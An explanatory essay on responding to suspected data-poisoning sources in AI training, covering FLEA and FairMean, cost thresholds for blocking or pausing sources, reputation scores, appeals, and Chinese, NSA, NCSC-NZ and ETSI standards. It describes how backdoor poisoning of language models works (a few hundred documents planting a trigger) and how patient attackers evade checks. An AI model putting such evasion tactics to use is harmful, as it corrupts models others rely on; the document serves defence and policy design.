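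Of 45,130 bans on Tor addresses, 77% cited the policy on Tor and only about 1% cited vandalism, so most were not a response to anything a particular user had done. A developer that refused data from everyone using an anonymity tool would also be judging people by how they connect. It might lose honest contributors who have good reasons to hide their identity, such as people living under censorship.

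### When removing a source protects minority groups

Poisoned data can also harm minority groups, in which case removing its source can protect them. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studied attacks that make a model less accurate or less fair. It measured fairness by the gap between groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 20 percentage points.

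For every pair of sources, FLEA estimates how much a model's accuracy could differ between the two, how much its fairness could differ, and how much the proportions of each group differ. It adds these three estimates to get the distance between the sources.

The researchers divided US census records by state into 51 sources and corrupted up to 25 of them. FLEA measures the distance from each source to its 26th-closest source, counting the source itself as the closest. Since at most 25 sources are corrupt, the 26th-closest to a corrupt source is at least as far away as the nearest honest source, even if all the corrupt sources resemble one another. FLEA keeps the 26 sources with the shortest distances and discards the rest.

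The table shows the worst results across the corruptions the researchers tried. The model without FLEA was trained with a method designed to be fair, but that method treated all the data as reliable.

| Corrupt sources | Accuracy without FLEA | Accuracy with FLEA | Gap between men and women without FLEA | Gap with FLEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 51 | 74.4% | 75.4% | 6.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 of 51 | 71.2% | 75.3% | 26.6 points | 0.6 points |
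| 25 of 51 | 58.2% | 74.0% | 26.1 points | 5.8 points |

An earlier method by Konstantinov and colleagues, which removes a source only when the evidence of tampering is strong, had no noticeable effect in these tests. It needs much more data to meet that standard.

FLEA produced better results but also discarded many honest sources. At the researchers' setting, it keeps 26 of the 51 sources no matter how few are corrupt, so when five were corrupt, it discarded at least 20 honest ones. This did little harm because the states' records were fairly similar and each state supplied up to 10,000 of them. Among the 100 hospitals, the same approach would keep 51 and could easily discard all five with unusual patients. A developer who is confident that most sources are honest can set FLEA to keep more sources.

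FLEA's mathematical guarantee also requires honest sources to be very similar. Each must differ from the population the model will serve by less than one-eighteenth of the smaller group's share. If that group makes up 10% of the population, no kind of record can be more than about 0.6 percentage points more or less common in a source than in the population. Hospitals with very different patients would exceed this limit.

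Discarding data can also hurt the worst-served participant more than the poisoned data does. In one *FairMean* test on small photographs, the participants held very different mixes of images, and the two malicious ones had swapped their labels. With ordinary averaging, the attack reduced the honest participants' average accuracy from 71.5% to 60.0%, and the worst-served honest participant's accuracy from 54.6% to 33.0%.

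The researchers compared several ways of combining the participants' updates under this attack.

| Method | How it treats updates | Average accuracy | Worst-served honest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | Counts them all equally | 60.0% | 33.0% |
| q-FFL | Gives more weight to participants the model serves badly | 62.7% | 38.4% |
| H-nobs | Adds a filter on the size of updates to q-FFL | 56.4% | 41.2% |
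| q-FFL with a trimmed mean | Drops the most extreme values before averaging | 34.3% | 8.7% |
| FairMean | Gives badly served participants more weight, up to a limit | 61.4% | 51.0% |

Filtering updates by size slightly improved accuracy for the worst-served participant but lowered the average. Dropping extreme values worked very badly, probably because many of those values came from honest participants with unusual images. The worst-served participant's accuracy was only 0.5% when extreme values were dropped and the attackers chose false labels at random instead of swapping them.

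FairMean keeps every participant. It multiplies each participant's update by a weight that depends on z, the model's loss on that participant's data:

a(z) = 1 + κz/(z + τ)

The developer chooses κ, which sets the maximum extra weight, and τ, which sets how quickly the weight rises. If both are 1, a participant with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 1.5 and one with a loss of 9 gets 1.9. The weight never reaches 2. An honest participant with unusual data therefore gets more influence, but a poisoner whose false labels produce a huge loss can't gain unlimited influence. The swapped labels still lowered FairMean's average accuracy by nearly nine points, from 70.2% without an attack.

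## How severe should the response be, and how should it end?

The right response to a suspicious source depends on how likely the source is to be malicious and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the source is malicious, H the harm a block would avoid if it is, and V the value a block would lose if the source is honest. Blocking beats doing nothing when

pH > (1 − p)V

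which is the same as

p > V/(V + H)

Suppose a malicious annotator would do $10,000 of harm, and replacing an honest one costs the developer $100. The threshold is then 100/10,100, or about 1%, so the developer would block almost anyone who aroused suspicion. But if a false block also costs the annotator $5,000 in earnings, the total cost of a false block, V, is $5,100 and the threshold rises to about 34%. In the earlier example of a check with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, 27% of the flagged contributors were poisoners, which is enough to justify blocking an annotator only if the developer ignores the annotator's losses.

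Now suppose the suspicious source is a newspaper archive that holds nearly all the available text in a rare language. If losing it would cost $90,000 and the possible harm is still $10,000, the developer should block it only if p is above 90%.

Nobody can measure V and H exactly, but only their ratio matters. The developer should block when the odds that the source is malicious, p/(1 − p), exceed V/H. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probability under a malicious source to its probability under an honest one. In the earlier example, the odds start at 20/980. A poisoner is 18 times as likely as an honest source to be flagged (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 0.37. Blocking the annotator requires odds of 0.51, so further evidence that is 1.4 times as likely to come from a poisoner would be enough. Blocking the archive requires odds of 9, so the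 further evidence would have to be about 25 times as likely. The new evidence must also be independent of the first flag, or the developer will count the same suspicion twice.

H includes only the harm that the block would prevent. If the annotator could still do half the damage through a new account, H falls to $5,000 and the threshold rises to about 50%. H also excludes harm from poisoned data already in the dataset. The developer may need to delete that data and retrain the model whether or not it blocks the source.

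### When a pause is better

A developer can also pause the source, hold its new records and pay someone to review the evidence. Suppose the review costs $500, and the delay costs another $500 if the source is honest. A malicious source does no harm during the review because the developer doesn't train on the held records.

The table shows the expected cost of each response when p is 27%. A 90% accurate review catches 90% of malicious sources and clears 90% of honest ones, and the developer always follows its result.

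| Response | Annotator (V = $5,100) | Rare-language archive (V = $90,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | $2,700 | $2,700 |
| Block | $3,723 | $65,700 |
| Pause, with a 90% accurate review | $1,507 | $7,705 |
| Pause, with a 99% accurate review | $929 | $1,549 |

For the annotator, even the weaker review is much better than blocking them or ignoring the flag. For the archive, the weaker review is worse than ignoring the flag, because it would wrongly fail an honest archive one time in ten. If the archive failed that review, the probability that it was malicious would rise only to 77%, short of the 90% needed for a block. The developer should therefore keep the archive whatever the weaker review finds, so there is no reason to run it. A 99% accurate review is worth having, since a failure would raise the probability to 97%.

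The developer might get a better review of the archive by hiring people who read the language to compare its articles with printed copies. That would probably cost more than $500, but it would be cheaper than ignoring the flag as long as it cost less than about $1,650.

A pause also has to be short. If the annotator loses $500 for every week without work, then after a little over four weeks a pause with the weaker review costs more than ignoring the flag. The developer should set a deadline and decide in advance what happens if the review is unfinished by then. In both examples, ignoring the flag costs less than blocking, so the developer should reinstate the source when the deadline passes. If p were higher, blocking could be the better default.

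### Who should pay for the review

In the earlier example, the check flagged 49 honest contributors and 18 poisoners. If each pause costs an honest contributor $500 in lost work, the check's mistakes cost those 49 people $24,500 in total, or an average of $24.50 for each of the 1,000 contributors.

The developer should usually cover the pay that honest contributors lose during a pause, since it chooses the check and decides how many false positives to tolerate. If it pays nothing for these mistakes, it has little reason to reduce them or to finish reviews quickly. Paying everyone during a pause would also reward those who poisoned the data, so the developer could hold the money and release it to each contributor the review clears.

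Charging a data vendor is easier to justify, because the vendor chose its suppliers and may have skipped checks it had promised to make. But a small vendor that supplies data in a rare language might leave the market if it had to pay for every false alarm. A contract could make the vendor pay only when the review finds that it broke its obligations.

### Down-weighting

Even when the evidence is weak, down-weighting a source sometimes costs at least as much as the cheaper of the two alternatives, ignoring and blocking. Suppose that counting a source's records at half weight halves both the harm they could do and the value they provide. For the annotator in the table, the expected cost would be about $3,200, halfway between the costs of ignoring and blocking. Any other weight would also give a cost between those two figures, so either ignoring or blocking would always be at least as good.

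Down-weighting works better when it reduces harm faster than it reduces value. This may happen with a backdoor, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce gibberish in the pretraining experiments described earlier and 100 were not. If a source supplied 200 of the poisoned documents in a larger attack, counting each one as a tenth of a document might bring the total below what the attack needs. The value of honest data may also fall slowly, because a model often learns more from the first thousand articles on a subject than from the next thousand.

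However, those experiments did not test down-weighted records, and a model may still learn a great deal from a rare record at a tenth of its normal weight. An attacker who knew the weight could also compensate by sending ten times as many records. Down-weighting therefore works best with a cap on how much each source can submit, although a cap would hurt the rare-language archive.

### Reputation and the patient attacker

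A reputation score adjusts a source's weight according to its record. In a simple version, the developer discards every batch that fails a check and weights the others by the share of the source's past batches that passed. A source that has passed 80% of its checks gets a weight of 0.8.

The table compares this with a rule that permanently blocks a source after its first failure. It shows how much data the developer would use from each source, measured in full-weight batches, if the source offered 100 batches. The reputation figures apply once the score has settled at its long-run level.

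| Source | Chance that a batch fails | Used if one failure means a block | Used with a reputation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest source | 2% | 42.5 | 96 |
| Poisoner | 20% | 4 | 64 |
| Honest source with unusual data | 60% | 0.7 | 16 |

A typical honest source loses only 4% of its contribution under the reputation score, but more than half under the blocking rule. However, the score also lets the poisoner keep contributing indefinitely. If each batch contains ten poisoned documents, 800 will reach the training set at a weight of 0.8, compared with 40 under the blocking rule.

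Neither response can correct a check that fails unusual honest data more often than poison. Any cutoff high enough to remove the poisoner, which scores 0.8, would also remove the honest source, which scores 0.4, so the developer would need a different kind of check. PoCQ partly allows for such mistakes by suspending participants whose updates look wrong instead of removing them permanently.

A patient attacker can do still better by building up a good record first. After 100 honest batches, ten failures in a row reduce the score only to 0.91. If the developer counted only the latest 20 batches, the same failures would reduce it to 0.5. But counting fewer batches is also harsher on a hospital whose scanner was faulty for two weeks, and it lets the attacker restore a perfect score with 20 honest batches.

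The blocking rule is vulnerable too if a good record leads to fewer checks. Suppose the developer audits every batch from newcomers but only one in 20 from trusted sources. If an audit catches 20% of poisoned batches, a trusted poisoner has a 1% chance of being caught on each batch. On average, 99 poisoned batches would get through before the block, compared with four from a newcomer. A developer can reward good work with better pay or more interesting tasks, but it should keep checking trusted sources often enough that building a reputation isn't worthwhile for an attacker.

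### Notice and appeal

A useful notice would identify the disputed records, describe the problem in plain language and state how long the pause will last. For example, an annotator can respond to "these 12 answers match text on a public website", and the developer doesn't have to reveal how its software found the match. If the developer has to hide some of the evidence from a suspected poisoner, it can still show that evidence to an independent reviewer.

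Explaining decisions may also help prevent repeat offences. Wikipedia editors who called their blocks unfair seemed more likely to offend again, though that evidence was weak.

China has detailed rules on managing annotators, but they don't cover most of this. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), lists data poisoning among the risks it addresses. Organisations that run annotation projects must train annotators, test them and then retest them regularly or when the rules change significantly. Anyone who fails loses permission to annotate, temporarily or permanently. An organisation that disqualifies an annotator over a security problem must also cut off that person's access to the platform and the data.

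When annotators disagree about a label, the standard has an arbitrator make the final decision and record it. It provides no arbitrator for disputed suspensions, and states no right for annotators to learn why they lost their qualification or to challenge the decision. By contrast, a related Chinese standard requires AI services to warn users that repeatedly entering forbidden content can lead to suspension.

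An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. A draft of SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024) would have barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task. The final standard only bars the same person from both annotating and reviewing, so it doesn't expressly stop a reviewer who rejected a label from arbitrating the dispute about it.

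Honest annotators can also lose work because of other people's mistakes. Under SAMR's final standard, if more than 5% of the annotations in a batch intended to make a model safer fail inspection, the organisation must void the whole batch. In a batch of 1,000, 51 bad annotations would cause it to throw out 949 good ones. The standard does not address whether the people who wrote those 949 still get paid. Voiding the batch is a sensible precaution if the organisation can't tell which other annotations are bad, but a failed batch is weak evidence against any one annotator.

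### Re-testing and return

A re-test is useful when an annotator failed because they misunderstood the instructions, since they can take more training and then show that they understand them. It is less useful against a poisoner who knows about the test and can pass it by answering honestly.

Suppose 27% of re-tested annotators are poisoners, and 99% of poisoners pass the re-test along with 90% of honest annotators. About 29% of those who pass will be poisoners, so passing makes an annotator slightly more suspicious. This happens because a careful poisoner is better at tests than the average honest annotator. The developer would learn more from re-examining work that the annotator submitted before learning they were under suspicion.

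A developer can also readmit the source on probation, checking every batch and holding them all until probation ends. If each poisoned batch has a 20% chance of failing, 11 batches give about a 91% chance of catching a source that is still poisoning its data. But if the check wrongly fails 2% of honest batches, an honest contributor has about a 20% chance of failing at least once in 11 batches. A failure during probation should therefore lead to another review, not an automatic block. Probation also can't catch a poisoner who waits until it is over, which is another reason to keep checking afterwards.

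The condition for lifting a block should match its cause. If someone stole an annotator's account, the block can end when the owner regains control and the developer has removed the thief's submissions. A hospital with a compromised scanner can return once it repairs or replaces the machine, and the developer then needs to block only the scans made while the fault was present.

A deliberate poisoner is the hardest case, because no test shows that a person has changed their mind. A permanent block is reasonable when the evidence is strong and the source is easy to replace. The developer should still allow an appeal if new evidence appears, even years later, such as signs that the account had been hijacked or that a rival had planted the records.

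### China's 5% rule

Few official rules specify when an AI developer should reject a whole source. The clearest is in SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support the official registration and testing of AI services that can influence public opinion.

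Before collecting data from a source (which can be a web domain, a data provider or an open dataset), the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must take another sample and apply the same limit before training.

This test checks for forbidden content rather than poisoning. It covers 29 types of risk, including pornography, discrimination and violations of privacy or copyright. It also covers political content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. A newspaper could therefore fail for honest reporting that the authorities dislike, which would remove a political viewpoint along with the source.

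A poisoned source could easily pass the check. If 250 of a source's 100,000 documents contain a backdoor, a random sample of 100 has a 78% chance of including none of them. Even if a few appeared in the sample, they would be below the 5% limit, and a harmless-looking trigger phrase followed by gibberish might not count as forbidden content.

The clauses on choosing sources do not set a minimum number of records to sample from each one. With 100 records, the developer rejects a source if six or more are bad. The number of bad records in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so if a share q of the source's records is bad, the chance of passing is

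P(pass) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(100, k) qᵏ(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from 100. The table gives the results for several values of q, assuming the reviewers judge every sampled record correctly.

| True share of bad content | Allowed by the rule? | Chance of failing one test | Chance of passing one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Yes | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | Yes | 38% | 62% |
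| 6% | No | 56% | 44% |
| 8% | No | 82% | 18% |

Requiring a source to pass two tests instead of one catches more bad sources but also rejects more acceptable ones. If the two samples are independent, a source with 8% bad content has only a 3% chance of passing both tests, but a developer would also reject about 155 of every 1,000 acceptable sources with 3% bad content.

A larger sample would avoid most of these errors. With 1,000 records, both the 3% source and the 8% source would get the wrong result less than 0.1% of the time. A developer could save work by starting with 100 records and checking more only when the result is close to the limit. Very small sources would still be a problem, because one bad page on a 19-page website is already more than 5% of the total.

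The standard is more exact about the dataset as a whole. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 records of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. At that sample size, a dataset with 5% bad content would pass less than 1% of the time. For individual sources, assessors review at least 10% of the developer's test logs instead of repeating the manual check, so a rejection due to chance could easily go unnoticed.

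SAMR also requires more than one source for each language and each type of data. This should make it easier for a developer to exclude a source without losing a whole language, but it could have the opposite effect where sources are scarce. If a language has only two usable websites and one fails the 5% test, the developer would no longer meet the requirement and would have to find another source or leave the language out.

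SAMR's companion standard on training data, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025), goes further by requiring every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this allows no more than 100 sources of text in any one language, while a web crawl may draw on millions of domains. The rule makes more sense if a developer can count many websites as one source. Otherwise, a requirement intended to increase variety would exclude most small publishers.

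### Poisoning in the Chinese standards

GB/T 45652 describes two kinds of data poisoning. Attackers may add many mislabelled or irrelevant records to make a model worse overall, or add records with particular features to cause errors on particular inputs. The standard recommends, but does not require, that developers look for such data and repair it or filter it out, and its assessment method lists this item as optional. A developer can therefore pass the assessment without looking for poisoned data, but not if it trains on a source that failed the 5% test.

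SAMR asked for even less in its draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), naming poisoning as a risk without asking developers to search for poisoned records.

The final version's record-keeping rules are compulsory and may help more. For each record, the developer must keep the web address, the name of the dataset and the organisation that supplied it, or an identifier for the user who entered it. It must also separate and label the batches used in training. A developer that later discovers poisoned data should then be able to find everything else from the same source. But SAMR's standard doesn't specify what to do about that source, so the developer must decide whether to delete a few records, pause the source or block it.

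GB/T 45654 adds a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors and deal with any found. It suggests further fine-tuning or machine unlearning as remedies, although experiments have found both unreliable. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies are competing to release new models.

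### Rules for compromised suppliers elsewhere

Western guidance deals with poisoning more directly but has no equivalent of the 5% rule. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends a signed log of every change to a dataset, partly so that developers can identify who supplied maliciously altered data. It advises developers to stop a training run and audit the whole database if the database fails its certificate check when the run begins. It also advises curators to remove any listed file that has changed or flag it for review. It sets no terms for suspending or reinstating the supplier.

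The agencies also suggest that developers require dataset providers to formally certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. An honest provider could sign the certificate and still pass on poisoned data that nobody had found. The certificate may be most useful later, if the developer learns that the provider knew about compromised data when it signed. The developer would then have evidence of dishonesty and a good reason to end the contract.

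For web data, the NSA guidance describes lists of trusted domains as "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommends favoring information that appears on many sites. But requiring agreement between sites would exclude most of the rare-language archive, whose articles may appear nowhere else. The guidance also recommends training data that represent all the relevant information on a topic, so a developer may have to relax one recommendation to follow the other.

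It also advises against storing suspicious data. This protects the dataset, but deleting disputed records would destroy the evidence a source needs to appeal. A newer document, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries, recommends keeping all outside data on isolated systems until tests show that it meets a basic level of security. A developer could also keep disputed records on these systems until the appeal period ends.

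The NCSC-NZ guidance says organisations should make sure their suppliers respond to security incidents and report them as soon as they discover them. Contracts should set out security requirements and who is responsible for what, and they can give the customer a right to audit the supplier. The guidance also recommends a plan for incidents in the AI supply chain. When tests suggest that a dataset is compromised, it advises developers to investigate and then correct or remove the dataset. It doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or when a supplier may return, so a developer that wants clear terms has to write them into the contract.

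For example, a contract could let the developer pause deliveries for 14 days when it finds suspicious records. The vendor would have to preserve its logs and identify the worker or subcontractor responsible, and the developer would have to share the disputed records. Deliveries would resume when the vendor had fixed the cause and a new sample had passed the integrity checks. If the vendor refused to cooperate, the developer could end the contract without proving that the vendor had poisoned any data. Without terms like these, a developer may end up paying for data it no longer trusts.

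The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recognises that some suppliers are hard to replace. The standard requires developers to document where their public training data came from, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training. The documentation should include at least the source and time of collection, so that developers can check whether a reported attack affected their data. Organisations that run AI systems should also be able to restore them to a known good state.

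Under ETSI's standard, an organisation may use a poorly documented or secured model or component if it can justify the choice, for instance because there is no other supplier. It must then assess the risk, add safeguards and share the documentation with the system's users. The clause doesn't mention datasets, but the same approach would suit the rare-language archive. The developer could keep using the archive, limit what a model trained on it can do without human approval, and tell the people who rely on that model why the source is under suspicion.
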